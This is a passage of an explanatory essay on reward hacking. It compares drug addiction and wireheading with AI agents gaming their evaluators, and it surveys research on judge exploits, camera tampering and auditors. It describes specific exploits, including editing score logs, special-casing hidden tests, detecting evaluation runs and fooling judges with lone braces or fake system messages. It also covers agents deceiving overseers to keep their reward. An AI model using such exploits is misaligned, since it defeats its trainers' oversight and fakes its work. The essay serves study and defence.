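| Contraception | Exploit | Usually not an exploit |

The version of the analogy based on evolutionary fitness is closer to the situation of AI developers, because the goal is not the agent's own. People know that sex evolved to be pleasant because it leads to reproduction, and they use contraception anyway. An AI could likewise understand its designers' purpose without sharing it.

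The other version adds a conflict within the agent. Someone addicted to heroin may wish to stop. An agent that wanted only reward would not have this conflict, because it would have nothing to regret.

### From rats to machines

In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner reported that rats with electrodes in their brains would repeatedly press a lever to send a small current through the electrodes. Yampolskiy (2014), in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, traces the word "wirehead" to these experiments. He writes that rats would cross an electrified grid to reach the lever, and that they neglected food, water and sleep until they died. He treats drug use as the classic human form of wireheading.

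Steve Omohundro had already widened the comparison in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), under the name "counterfeit utility". For example, a forger prints money without producing anything worth buying, and a student changes a grade without learning the subject. But Omohundro expected a rational machine to avoid such behaviour. Suppose a chess machine's goal is to win games, and it keeps count of its wins in memory. Its model of the world will predict that raising the count wins no additional games, so it has no reason to do it.

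Yampolskiy was less confident and considered the problem unsolved for machines that can improve themselves. Both real examples available in 2014 came from Eurisko, a program that Doug Lenat developed in the late 1970s and that could rewrite its own rules. One of its rules did nothing but find highly rated rules and add itself to the list of rules that had proposed them, which earned it a very high rating. Another time, Eurisko changed its standards so that avoiding errors counted as much as making discoveries, and then shut itself off for the night.

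Neither case involves anything like pleasure or craving, and Yampolskiy knew of no way to make a computer feel pleasure or pain as people do. Any predictions about machines drawn from addiction must rest on how brains learn, which scientists can describe as an algorithm.

### An error that learning cannot cancel

The best-known attempt to do so is by the neuroscientist David Redish. Redish (2004), in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, starts with temporal-difference learning, a method in which an agent learns the value $V$ of each state, meaning the future reward it can expect from there. When the agent leaves state $S_k$ and enters state $S_l$, it computes the prediction error $\delta$ and corrects the earlier value:

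$$\delta = \gamma^d\,[R(S_l)+V(S_l)] - V(S_k), \qquad V(S_k) \leftarrow V(S_k) + \eta\,\delta.$$

Here $R$ is the reward, $\gamma$ is the discount rate, $d$ is the time the agent spent in $S_k$, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. If the outcome is better than predicted, $\delta$ is positive and $V(S_k)$ rises. Once $V(S_k)$ predicts the outcome correctly, $\delta$ is zero and learning stops.

Redish assumes that a drug also produces a dopamine surge $D$ by acting directly on the brain's chemistry. The prediction error becomes

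$$\delta = \max\big\{\gamma^d\,[R(S_l)+V(S_l)] - V(S_k) + D(S_l),\; D(S_l)\big\}.$$

$\delta$ never falls below $D$, however high the agent's expectations are. Every dose therefore registers as better than expected, and the value of the state that led to it rises again.

In Redish's simulations, the drug has an ordinary reward of $R=1$ and a surge of $D=0.025$. The table below uses these numbers with a learning rate of 0.5, no discounting, and nothing of value after the reward. Food has the same $R$ and no surge.

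| Times received | Food: $\delta$ | Food: value afterwards | Drug: $\delta$ | Drug: value afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 1.025 | 0.513 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.513 | 0.769 |
| 3 | 0.250 | 0.875 | 0.256 | 0.897 |
| 6 | 0.031 | 0.984 | 0.032 | 1.009 |
| 7 | 0.016 | 0.992 | 0.025 | 1.021 |
| 100 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.025 | 2.184 |
| 1,000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.025 | 13.434 |

At first the two rewards are almost indistinguishable. From the seventh dose on, each dose adds 0.0125 to the drug's value, and the model puts no limit on this increase. By the 166th dose, the drug is worth more than a natural reward three times its size.

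The growth depends entirely on the lower limit for $\delta$. If the drug merely added 0.025 to each prediction error, the value would settle at 1.025, because the agent would learn to expect the extra amount. The important claim is therefore that expectation cannot cancel the surge, which can be very small.

The model explains several features of addiction. Redish's simulated agent chooses actions with probability proportional to their learned value, so it becomes steadily more likely to take the drug, but it can still choose an alternative if the reward is large enough. Raising the cost reduced its choices of a natural reward about twice as steeply as its choices of the drug. Redish suggests that this is why programmes that give people vouchers for avoiding cocaine are only partly effective, and predicts that they will work best early in the transition from casual use to addiction.

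Redish thought it highly unlikely that value grows without limit, since the brain adapts to repeated doses. In one variation, every dose made dopamine 1% less effective. With the numbers above, the drug's value would level off at a little over 2, still twice its ordinary reward.

### Blocking

Experiments with ordinary rewards support the model's assumption about dopamine well. Keiflin and Janak describe a 2013 experiment by Steinberg and colleagues that used an effect called *blocking*. If a rat has learned that a tone predicts sugar water, and a visual signal then appears together with the tone, the rat learns little about the visual signal. The tone already predicts the sugar, so there is no error to learn from. Steinberg and colleagues artificially activated dopamine neurons while rats drank the fully expected sugar. These rats did learn about the visual signal, and they later approached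 the sugar dispenser when the signal appeared alone. Activating the neurons at other times had no such effect.

An artificial burst of dopamine can therefore have the effect that Redish proposes for $D$. Cocaine also seems to produce bursts of this kind. In rats, the dopamine response to food fades as the food becomes predictable, but the response to cocaine persists after the rats have learned to expect the drug.

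Redish also made the riskier prediction that blocking should not occur with drugs. If a drug always produces a positive error, rats should learn about a second signal even when the first already predicts the drug. Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler tested this with cocaine in 2007 and found blocking, which is the most direct evidence against the model.

How badly this damages the model depends on the size of $D$. With the numbers in the table, a second signal would gain only 0.0125 per pairing, or about 0.13 after ten pairings, while a signal learned from scratch would reach about 1.06. In a short experiment, such slow learning could easily look like complete blocking. The cocaine result is therefore strong evidence against a large surge that learning can't cancel, but weaker evidence against a small one, which would still be enough to produce the long-run growth.

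A test with nicotine gave a different result. *The Absence of blocking in nicotine high-responders* describes 134 rats that received either food or nicotine, paired with one signal for ten days and then with two signals for four days. Among the rats given food, 59% of lever presses were for the second signal when it was blocked, compared with 69% when it was not. Among those given nicotine, the difference was not statistically significant. This favours Redish only slightly, because a significant result for food and a non-significant one for nicotine don't establish that the two rewards differ.

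Later modellers kept most of the framework but dropped the failed prediction. *A neurocomputational model for cocaine addiction* (2009) adds a reward threshold that rises with long-term use, and it predicts blocking with cocaine. Some later measurements also suggest that prediction errors weaken in addiction. Keiflin and Janak cite a study in which dopamine signals linked to cocaine-seeking had greatly diminished in animals whose drug use had escalated. Neuroscience News' *How Cocaine Rewires Brain’s Reward System* reports a study in which people with cocaine addiction showed weaker prediction errors than usual because their brains responded less to the rewards they received. Both findings make endless growth less plausible, though they don't rule out a surge early in drug use.

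### Wanting and liking

The psychologists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge offer a rival account of what dopamine does. They separate *liking*, the pleasure of getting a reward, from *wanting*, the pull of a reward or its signals on behaviour. On their account, dopamine mainly drives wanting, and repeated drug use makes this system oversensitive, so the sight of a syringe can make a person intensely want a drug they no longer much enjoy.

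Redish's model doesn't require pleasure either, and Redish compares its learned values to wanting rather than liking. But in Redish's model the drug teaches the brain a false value, while in Robinson and Berridge's account it amplifies the brain's response to values that may be correct.

In *Repeated Cocaine Exposure Facilitates the Expression of Incentive Motivation*, rats first learned that a signal predicted a reward, and some then received cocaine. When the signal appeared later, the 11 rats given cocaine pressed a lever more than before, while the 13 others did not. Cocaine could not have affected the original learning, because it came afterwards. The samples were small, but amplified wanting explains the result much more easily than a false prediction error does.

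Wanting can also conflict with choice. *Conditioned stimuli associated with cocaine* reports that rats chose grain over cocaine in about 70–80% of trials. The researchers then stopped rewarding lever presses. Once the rats had given up pressing, the researchers brought back the signals that had accompanied each reward. The signals now led the rats to seek cocaine more than grain.

Addiction resembles training with a faulty score if drugs teach false values. The rival account, that drugs amplify wanting, weakens this comparison with reward hacking. It places the fault in how strongly a signal motivates the animal, and the usual reinforcement learning algorithms don't represent that strength as a separate quantity that could go wrong.

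### Addiction as proxy failure

John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, place addiction in a general theory of how proxies fail. In 1902, for example, French officials in Hanoi tried to reduce the rat population by paying for rat tails. Residents cut off tails and released the rats, and some bred rats for the money. John and colleagues describe such cases as a *regulator* pursuing a *goal* by rewarding *agents* according to a *proxy*.

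In addiction, the regulator is a set of brain circuits that determines which behaviour gets priority. The proxy consists of dopamine signals and the strengths of the connections they modify, and the goal is the organism's fitness or wellbeing. The agents are neural representations of actions and stimuli, which compete for attention and time but cannot intend to cheat. If taking a drug increases the proxy directly, the brain strengthens the representations that lead to taking it.

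This version of the analogy fits training better than it fits a scheming machine. The competing representations correspond to an agent's possible behaviours, and training strengthens whichever ones score well, as REINFORCE strengthens a special-cased repair. Addiction therefore supports the premise that selecting for a proxy can reinforce an exploit without anyone planning it, but it isn't evidence that the resulting agent wants reward for its own sake.

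John and colleagues say that the pressure doesn't always produce failure. Most people restrain impulses to use drugs, with help from laws and social expectations. The theory also needs a way to show that the person's behaviour conflicts with their goal. The economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy argued in 1988 that people who take drugs are acting on their preferences, in which case their drug use isn't a failure.

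Redish's original model has a similar difficulty. Keiflin and Janak point out that if an agent always prefers the action it values most, it should regard taking the drug as the right decision, yet many people in treatment say it isn't. They describe a 2013 model by Keramati and Gutkin in which the brain learns values at several levels, so the decision to smoke can have a low value even though reaching for the packet has a very high one.

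Ainslie's (2024) reply to John and colleagues, *Behavioral proxies compete by the time courses of their rewards*, explains the conflict by timing. Ainslie argues that natural selection is too slow to guide a person's choices, so the goals people pursue must come from patterns of reward. Addictive behaviour earns reward the same way any other behaviour does, and in his view it differs only in that people prefer it temporarily, while a real goal survives changes in preference.

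One cause of temporary preference is *hyperbolic discounting*, in which the value of a reward falls steeply over short delays and slowly over long ones. Suppose a reward of size $A$ that is $t$ days away has a present value of $A/(1+t)$. A person can have a drug worth 4 on Friday or, by abstaining, something worth 10 on Monday. Ten days before that Friday, the drug is worth $4/11 \approx 0.36$ and abstaining is worth $10/14 \approx 0.71$, so the person plans to abstain. When Friday comes, the drug is worth 4 and abstaining is worth $10/4 = 2.5$, so they take the drug.

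A standard reinforcement learning agent doesn't change its mind like this. It compares 4 with $10\gamma^3$ on the Friday, and the ratio between the two is the same ten days earlier. If it prefers to edit its log today, it will have preferred the same plan last week. By Ainslie's criterion this is a stable goal rather than an addiction, and only the designers have reason to call it a failure. (Ainslie's criterion has an awkward consequence for people too, since someone who steadily preferred heroin for life would not count as addicted.)

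### How machines differ from drug users

Addiction is good evidence that a learning system can come to pursue a signal even when this does great harm to whatever the signal normally accompanies. We can't infer much from it about how often machines will do the same, because machines differ from brains, and face different situations from drug users, in ways that affect the outcome.

Editing a reward differs from producing Redish's surge. Suppose the hotel's agent edits its log so that every repair scores 1. This raises $R$, and ordinary learning soon raises the agent's values until they predict the new scores, when they stop rising. To copy the effect of $D$, the agent would have to alter the prediction error inside the training program to keep it positive forever. The agent could still prefer editing its log to doing repairs, but that preference would not keep growing.

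Artificial sweetener is therefore a closer match for most reward hacking. Saccharin supplies no energy, but its sweetness triggers the reward for sugar while the sense of taste works as it evolved to. *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats* finds that rats given a direct choice often prefer water sweetened with saccharin to cocaine. Cocaine had done better in a test of how hard rats would work for a reward, but it is a stimulant, which may itself have made them work harder. When the researchers added a ten-minute wait after each reward, the rats' effort for cocaine fell to about the same level as for the sweet water.

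These choices also show how competing drives can protect an animal. Heroin doesn't remove the need to eat, and a person's loyalty to their children has sources that the drug doesn't control. A machine trained on a single score may have less protection. If its evaluator combines marks for correct code, politeness and safety into one number, the machine can get the reward for all three by editing that number. Training may still have made the machine want correct code, politeness and safety for their own sake, in which case it would risk losing them by editing the score.

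People can also foresee addiction, and avoid heroin because they are sure that trying it would make them want it. Turner uses this point to argue that an intelligent agent might resist pursuing reward. But people refuse because they judge the future by their present goals. Someone who wants to be a good parent, for example, can see that heroin would interfere. An agent that already plans for reward would see only that tampering brings more of it, so foresight would lead it to tamper sooner.

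A drug usually attracts people only after they have tried it. *Prelude to Passion*, a study of how the brain responds to hidden images, notes that people who have never used cocaine don't show the arousal that cocaine cues produce in users, because the response depends on learning. Similarly, $D$ has no effect in Redish's model until the agent takes the drug, and REINFORCE can't strengthen an exploit that the agent never tries. An agent that plans, however, can pursue an exploit it has never tried. Ring and Orseau's reward maximiser would use the delusion box as soon as it thought the box was likely enough to exist. Keeping a model away from exploits during training may therefore prevent it from learning a habit of using them, but not from planning to use them.

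The most worrying difference is in competence. *Drug addicts and deceptively aligned agents*, by Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner, draws on Mir-Montazeri's work as a doctor on a psychiatric ward to describe a composite patient who repeatedly returns to his family, persuades them he has changed, and disappears with their money and valuables. In their view, such patients deceive people because they need help from people who would refuse it if they knew what it was for, and this reason would also apply to a machine. But heavy drug use gradually impairs a person's thinking, which limits the harm they can do. Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner point out that AI has no such limit by default.

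The REINFORCE rule supports this claim. Once an agent has edited its log for long enough, every run's return $G$ is 1 and the baseline $b$, the average of recent returns, is also 1, so $G-b$ is zero and the weights stop changing. The agent stops improving but keeps the skills it had. It may have no use for them, like Aslanides's simulated agent, which did nothing worthwhile after reaching its tile. The skills become dangerous if the agent has to keep people from restoring the log.

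Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner say that patients treated for drug use rarely stay sober unless they want to, and that treatment is meant to strengthen the other things they value. But an agent that cares only about reward has no other values to strengthen, and it would see treatment as an attempt to take its reward away.

### Reward as evidence

A person who refuses heroin does not seem to treat reward as the thing worth having. *Evidentialism about Reward* (de Font-Reaulx, 2026) builds a theory of reward on this observation. Standard reinforcement learning gives reward two roles: it updates the agent's values, and it is what the agent tries to maximise. De Font-Reaulx argues that these roles are separate in people. Reward signals are simple and innate, and they serve as evidence about what de Font-Reaulx calls *basic value*, the quantity that the mind tries to estimate and obtain.

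Reward can be compared to sight. A person uses the light on their retina to judge how far away an object is, but the judgement is about the object, not the retina. A reward that someone manufactures is then like an optical illusion: misleading evidence that a person can disregard if they know where it came from.

Suppose the hotel's agent thinks there is an even chance that a repair is good. Good repairs score full marks 90% of the time and bad ones 10% of the time, so full marks should raise its confidence to 90%. If the agent has edited the log, however, every repair scores full marks whether it is good or bad, so the score carries no information and the agent's confidence should stay at 50%. An agent that wanted good repairs would gain nothing by editing the log, and would lose a useful source of evidence.

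This explains how people can know about a drug's pleasure and still refuse it. It also naturally explains ambivalence, but here the comparison with illusions partly counts against de Font-Reaulx. Two lines of equal length can still look unequal to someone who has measured them, and a person may still have a craving after learning that it comes from a chemical. In Redish's model, the drug raises the learned value of taking it whatever the person believes about the source, so knowing that a reward is misleading may correct someone's judgement without changing their behaviour.

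The theory also requires most of the evidence to be sound. De Font-Reaulx shows that ordinary temporal-difference learning can still find the right values if the signal is correct on average, but not if it is systematically misleading. Someone who wants to eat healthily and judges food by its sweetness will learn the wrong lesson from every meal. Another source of information would help, such as a label saying that a doughnut contains 600 calories. An AI whose evaluator is flawed in the same way throughout training would also need another source.

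De Font-Reaulx concludes that a rational agent of this kind would not wirehead. Human drug use can't confirm that prediction for machines, because standard reinforcement learning gives an agent no goal separate from its reward. The hotel's agent would treat an edited score as bad evidence only if its designers gave it a separate goal, with the score as evidence of whether it had met that goal.

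## Why a smarter evaluator moves the problem

An AI that treats its score as evidence of something else still needs most of that evidence to be sound. A more intelligent evaluator is the obvious way to achieve this. It would recognise four copied dates as a fake repair and stop that exploit, but according to the relocation argument, it will usually leave another exploit elsewhere.

A more intelligent evaluator is better at turning its inputs into a score. But its intelligence doesn't give it more inputs, protect the score from tampering when it is sent or stored, or correct the instructions about what to judge. And if the evaluator gained its intelligence through training, something else scored it during that training and may also have had flaws.

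The argument gives little indication of how serious a new weakness would be. It might be as bad as the old one, or so hard to reach that no agent ever uses it.

### From hidden tests to a reviewer that runs the code

Suppose the hotel builds its tests from past bookings and moves them to a computer that the agent can't read, so the agent can no longer copy dates from a file. If the agent guesses where the tests come from, it can write the program to add a night to every stay that crosses the end of February in 2020 or 2024. The program then passes every hidden test but still charges the 2028 guest for three nights.

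Real tests often have such gaps. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of software repair tasks. On 28.5% of the sampled tasks, an automated attacker found a patch that passed the tests but was known to be wrong. Tests written by a language model had the opposite problem, since 61.9% of them were defective and rejected the correct repair.

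The hotel next has a language model review the code. The model rejects the new rule because it names only two years. But the agent wrote the text that the model reviews, so the agent could add a comment claiming that a calendar library handles later years, or put the rule in a file that the model doesn't receive.

A reviewer that can run the program would make a booking for February 2028 and find the comment false. But the agent's program now runs on the reviewer's computer. The program could recognise trial bookings by their missing card payments and count correctly only for those, or it could alter the tool that reports the result. A reviewer that only reads the code is safe from the second attack.

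| Evaluator | Exploit it stops | Weakness left |
|---|---|---|
| Visible tests | None of those above | The agent can read the answers |
| Hidden tests | Copying dates | The tests cover only past stays |
| Model that reads the code | A rule for two named years | The agent writes what the model reads |
| Reviewer that runs the code | False comments | The program can detect a trial or interfere with it |

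Each exploit takes more skill than the last, while the honest repair gets no harder. Suppose failed exploits carry no penalty. Copying dates always worked and took 0.05 in effort, so it was worth 0.95. Fooling the last reviewer might take 0.30 in effort and succeed 90% of the time, so it would be worth 0.60. For the strong agent in the earlier example, honest work is worth 0.75 on the ordinary repair and 0.05 on the hard one. The better reviewer therefore makes honest work the agent's best option on the ordinary repair, but faking is still its best option on the hard one.

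### Better judgement, same instructions

An experiment at the data company Scale AI separated an evaluator's errors of judgement from errors in what it was told to judge. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to answer medical and science questions. A second model, the verifier, marked each answer against a *rubric*, a list of criteria written for that question. The researchers compared a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, and used three leading models as a reference panel.

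At regular intervals, the researchers measured how much of the policy's newly earned credit all three panel members rejected. On medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weak verifier, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong verifier. Overall, the weak verifier gave about seven times as many undeserved credits as the strong one.

The rubric was still a problem. The panel preferred the model trained with the strong verifier on 85.8% of medical prompts when it compared answers using the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without the rubric. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something in the answer, probably because it is easier to list the facts an answer should include than the ways it could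 mislead.

"Moved" is a slightly misleading word for this result, because the rubrics were just as incomplete under the weak verifier. Overall quality fell by 2.26 points on a seven-point scale with the weak verifier and by 0.95 with the stronger one. The stronger verifier therefore removed more than half the harm, and no verifier that followed the rubric faithfully could have removed the rest.

### Who scored the evaluator?

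Suppose the hotel's reviewer learned its judgement from repairs that programmers had labelled good or bad. If confident comments often fooled the programmers, the reviewer will have learned to favour repairs that have them. The hotel could replace the programmers with a stronger model, but that model also had to learn its judgement from something. This chain ends only with people or with a fixed rule that nobody trained.

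A chain of evaluators can reduce errors as well as pass them on. If three labellers each independently make mistakes on 10% of repairs, their majority verdict is wrong on only 2.8%. If the same comments mislead all three, the majority is wrong 10% of the time. Voting therefore tends to remove independent mistakes but not shared ones, which are the ones an agent can learn to cause. AI judges seem to share many mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading judges were equivalent to only about two independent votes.

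Amodei and colleagues suggested in 2016 that the reward function could itself be an agent that searches for behaviour the trained system rates highly but a person would rate poorly. They added that this checking agent must be "more powerful (in a somewhat subtle sense)" than the agent it checks. If power meant general ability, no agent could adequately check the most capable one.

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that an evaluator's ability alone is not enough to prevent reward hacking. They used gpt-oss-120b as a "gold-standard" judge and trained smaller judges to imitate its scores. When a small judge scored without reasoning first, the policy's reward rose while its gold-standard score eventually fell, as is typical of reward hacking. When the judge reasoned before scoring, the gold-standard score rose as well.

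The apparent success was an exploit, because the policy had learned to write answers that persuaded judges without doing what users asked. These answers also fooled gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1. In creative writing, GPT-4.1 preferred them to Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers about 90% of the time, even though the policy came from Llama-3.1-8B, a far weaker model than either judge. Using a better judge in training had moved the failure to the evaluators that researchers rely on to detect such failures.

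### A camera that shows the right picture

A judge of any intelligence would miss some failures because it never receives the information needed to detect them. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, consider a model trained to predict what cameras will show, and a planner that picks actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* illustrates the problem with a diamond in a vault. Under one plan the diamond stays in the vault, and under another someone tampers with the cameras so that it only appears to stay. The two videos can be identical, so anyone who judges only by the video must score the plans equally.

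The prediction model may still contain the missing fact, since it had to predict what would happen to the cameras. Christiano and colleagues ask how to train it to report such facts. Rewarding answers that people believe are correct isn't enough, because a model that reports what a person would conclude from the video earns the same reward, in every case people can check, as one that reports the facts it contains. This resembles Cohen's box-and-camera example, where two explanations of reward fit all of the agent's experience.

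More cameras help only if they remain outside the agent's control. Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* considers keeping some sensors secret from the agent. The agent might deduce where they are from information about people's past behaviour, and then predict what a person would conclude from all the sensors.

Another proposal is to look for a short experiment that would reveal tampering. But an experiment can itself tamper with the sensors and produce alarming evidence in a room where nothing was wrong. Designers might therefore treat a room as suspicious only if the alarming evidence takes very few steps to produce. Suppose tampering for $10N+100$ steps creates a deception that takes $N$ steps to reveal. After 200 steps of tampering, 10 steps reveal it. After 1,200 steps of tampering, revealing it takes 110 steps, but tampering with an untouched room could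 produce alarming evidence in about 100, so the heavily tampered room would look safer than the untouched one.

The center claims that such failures are possible but doesn't estimate how likely they are. For a hotel, a bank statement outside the agent's reach would be an excellent extra sensor. The problem is harder to dismiss when the agent understands the sensors better than the people who installed them do. In *benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, Redwood Research describes test datasets it built for a simpler version of the problem.

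### Fourteen exploits and seven judges

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin tested whether they could predict which of a judge's weaknesses a policy would exploit. They trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on maths problems with whole-number answers. A judge model compared each answer with the correct one and supplied the only reward. A separate checker recorded whether each answer was actually correct, but did not affect training.

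The researchers studied 14 patterns that fool some judges. These include a single opening brace, the words "Thought process:" with nothing after them, an unsupported claim that the answer is correct, and text that imitates a system message. For each judge they measured the *false-positive rate*, the share of 471 problems on which it accepted the pattern as a correct answer. They also measured the policy's *propensity*, how often it produced the pattern before reinforcement learning. They combined the two as

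$$\text{exposure} = 256 \times \text{propensity} \times \text{false-positive rate},$$

which is the expected number of rewarded uses per training step, because each step contained 256 answers.

The untrained policy produced these patterns only 19 times in 174,760 answers. The researchers therefore added examples to an earlier stage of training, where each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the data. They did 36 main runs: 24 with four core judges, nine with three further judges, and three controls without planted patterns.

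A policy exploited its judge in 12 of the 36 runs. The pattern it exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest false-positive rate in only six and the highest propensity in only two. In six later runs with just two planted patterns, the policy again started with the higher-exposure pattern every time. In one of these runs, it started with claiming to be correct without proof. It made such claims in 1.4% of its answers, and the judge accepted them 90% of the time, for an exposure of 3.2. It imitated a system message more often, in 1.9% of answers, but the judge accepted only 30% of these, for an exposure of 1.4.

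All the exploitation occurred on hard problems, which the original policy had solved in one or two of eight attempts. None occurred on problems it had solved in five to seven. The training method, GRPO, compares eight answers to the same problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If the judge accepts a fraction $q$ of a group, the boost for an accepted answer is

$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}.$$

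For the judges that could be fooled, $q$ was around 0.2 on hard problems and 0.65 on easy ones, so an accepted exploit received a boost about 2.6 times as large on hard problems as on easy ones. This is a mechanical reason to expect, as predicted earlier, that agents mostly exploit tasks they can't do honestly.

In the most direct test of relocation, the researchers then repeated four runs with a fixed rule blocking one pattern. The policy exploited the judge in all four. In two runs, the rule blocked the pattern with the highest false-positive rate, and the policy exploited the same pattern as before. In the other two, the rule blocked the pattern the policy had previously exploited, and the policy exploited another instead after a delay of only 10 or 20 steps. Predictions from exposure, recorded beforehand, were right in three of the four runs.

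Accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor guide to safety, as the results for the core judges show:

| Judge | Accuracy on the policy's ordinary answers | Hard-problem runs with exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 93.3% | 1 of 3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 96.7% | 3 of 3 |
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | 97.9% | 3 of 3 |
| xVerify-0.5B-I | 98.5% | 0 of 3 |

R1-Distill-Verifier is a version of the DeepSeek judge that its developers trained further to check answers. The training made it more accurate but easier to fool. It accepted the lone brace on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original. A test on ordinary answers would not have revealed this weakness, because they are rarely just a brace.

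These results come from one small policy trained for 300 steps, and from patterns that researchers already knew. The three control runs, which had no planted patterns, showed no exploitation. The experiment is therefore good evidence about where exploitation will appear if a policy tries several exploits, but weak evidence about how often policies will start trying them.

### The judge that was never exploited

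xVerify, in the last row of the table, supplied the reward in six runs, three on hard problems and three on easy ones, and no policy exploited it. The same starting policies, with the same planted habits, did exploit other judges, so a lack of attempts can't explain the result. xVerify accepted each of the 14 patterns on at most 0.4% of problems.

xVerify is also the smallest of the seven judges, with a third as many weights as the policy it judged, but a judge with 35 billion weights accepted the lone brace on 85% of problems. A checker can evidently withstand a policy larger than itself, which suggests that the "subtle sense" of power in Amodei and colleagues' condition depends more on what a checker is built to do than on its size. xVerify is trained to return one of two verdicts. Gupta and Joshi report similar robustness in other verifiers that classify an answer directly, while in up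 to 78% of cases simple patterns fooled verifiers that write out a judgement.

According to the relocation argument, xVerify's remaining weakness should lie in its task. xVerify checks only the final answer, so faulty reasoning that reaches the right number earns full reward. But when answers are whole numbers, a policy can rarely get the right one without working through most of the problem, so this weakness offers little to exploit.

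Simple repairs sometimes work on agents too. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI assistants, describes an agent that learned during training to overwhelm its judge with increasingly complicated code. The developers added a general check on the style of its output, and the reward hacking stopped. Gupta and Joshi also cite a study of tool-using agents in which securing the graders cut exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing task success. These results don't rule out exploits that a longer search would find, but they show that blocking one exploit doesn't always produce another.

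### Help for the evaluator

The most general reply to the relocation argument is that checking work can be easier than doing it. Someone who can't program can show that the 2028 bill is wrong by making one trial booking. Leike and colleagues' proposal for training reward models relies on checking being easier. If it is, a modest evaluator could supervise a much more capable agent.

The evaluator's advantage depends on what it has to show. It is easier to show that a booking program is wrong, which takes one bad booking, than to show that it is right, which means ruling out every bad booking. Checking can also become harder as the work improves. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a verifier without reference answers rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% of those from strong ones, presumably because the strong models' mistakes were more convincing.

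In *debate*, one AI defends the repair, and another earns reward for showing the judge a fault in it. This makes the judge's task easier, because it only has to try the booking that the critic names instead of searching all possible bookings. Debate helps a lot when the critic can find the fault and the judge can confirm it. It helps much less if both AIs share a blind spot, or if the evidence is camera footage that one of them controls. The judge may also start to reward the more persuasive debater even when it is wrong, which moves the weakness from checking the repair to judging the argument.

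Combining quick checks with rare, careful ones also helps. If the hotel inspects 5% of repairs thoroughly and otherwise trusts its visible tests, the deduction for a discovered exploit would have to be more than 17 times the full score for the strong agent to prefer honest work on the hard repair.

Amodei and colleagues suggest a design that avoids such huge penalties. The agent's real reward is the result of the careful inspection, which it sees only occasionally, and it uses more easily obtained signals to predict what an inspector would conclude. A cleaning robot would then have no reason to hide a mess under the rug, because that would only make the user's reaction a worse guide to its real reward. The agent would learn more slowly, however, and the design depends entirely on the inspection being sound.

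Rare inspections work less well if the imperfect evaluator's score still counts as reward. In experiments that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers alternated a flawed verifier with a perfect one. Using the perfect verifier every ten steps was enough to rescue policies whose progress had stalled. Preventing a complete collapse required using it every two steps, and even then the policy kept producing the exploit.

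### Auditors trained against a hacker

Instead of waiting for a policy to find exploits, developers can train a model to look for them. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, set two models against each other. A "hacker" tries to get high scores from a fixed reward model without detection. An "auditor" reads the reward model's internal activity and learns to distinguish the hacker's exploits from good answers. Each adapts to the other. The researchers then freeze the auditor and use it to train an ordinary policy, with the reward

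$$R_{\text{gated}} = R \times A^{\gamma},$$

where $R$ is the original reward, $A$ is the auditor's estimate of the probability that the answer is genuine, and $\gamma$ sets how severely doubt reduces the reward. With $\gamma = 1$, an answer worth 10 that the auditor considers 20% likely to be genuine earns 2.

On programming tasks, ordinary reinforcement learning raised the rate of gaming in Llama-3.1-8B from 3.8% to 56.9%. With the auditor, the rate was 18.4%, and the policy solved slightly more problems. Retraining the reward model on the hacker's exploits, without the auditor, resulted in a rate of 32.3%, so watching for exploits during training reduced gaming beyond what a better reward model achieved.

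Still, 18.4% is nearly five times the original rate. Beigi and colleagues argue that freezing the auditor is safe because the hacker tested it harder than ordinary training would. That is plausible for a policy of similar ability, but a more capable one might find exploits that the hacker never tried. The gaming figures also depend on another evaluator that could be wrong, since GPT-4 judged which programs were cheating.

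Another experiment in Gupta and Joshi's survey shows that a judge can keep some weaknesses without harm. Researchers searched for short strings that fooled a judge and trained it to reject them. False positives during reinforcement learning fell from 655 to 42 over ten runs, and the training prevented all eight of the collapses that had occurred on two sets of problems. Another search then found new strings that fooled the improved judges between 9% and 31% of the time, but the policies hadn't exploited these weaknesses.

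### Machine-checked proof

A proof checker is the strongest case against the argument that a smarter evaluator moves the problem. In Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can verify, a small program called the kernel checks that each step of a proof follows from the rules. Confident comments in the proof don't affect the result. The kernel also doesn't rely on a sample of cases, since a proof about all dates covers every one.

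The hotel could require a proof that, for every arrival and departure date, the program's answer equals the number of nights between them. A program with special cases for four stays would fail. A program that treats every fourth year as a leap year by honest mistake would also fail, because 2100 is not a leap year.

But someone has to define the calendar in Lean. If the hotel's definition makes every fourth year a leap year, an agent can prove the mistaken program correct. The kernel correctly accepts the proof, because it checks only whether the proof establishes the formal statement.

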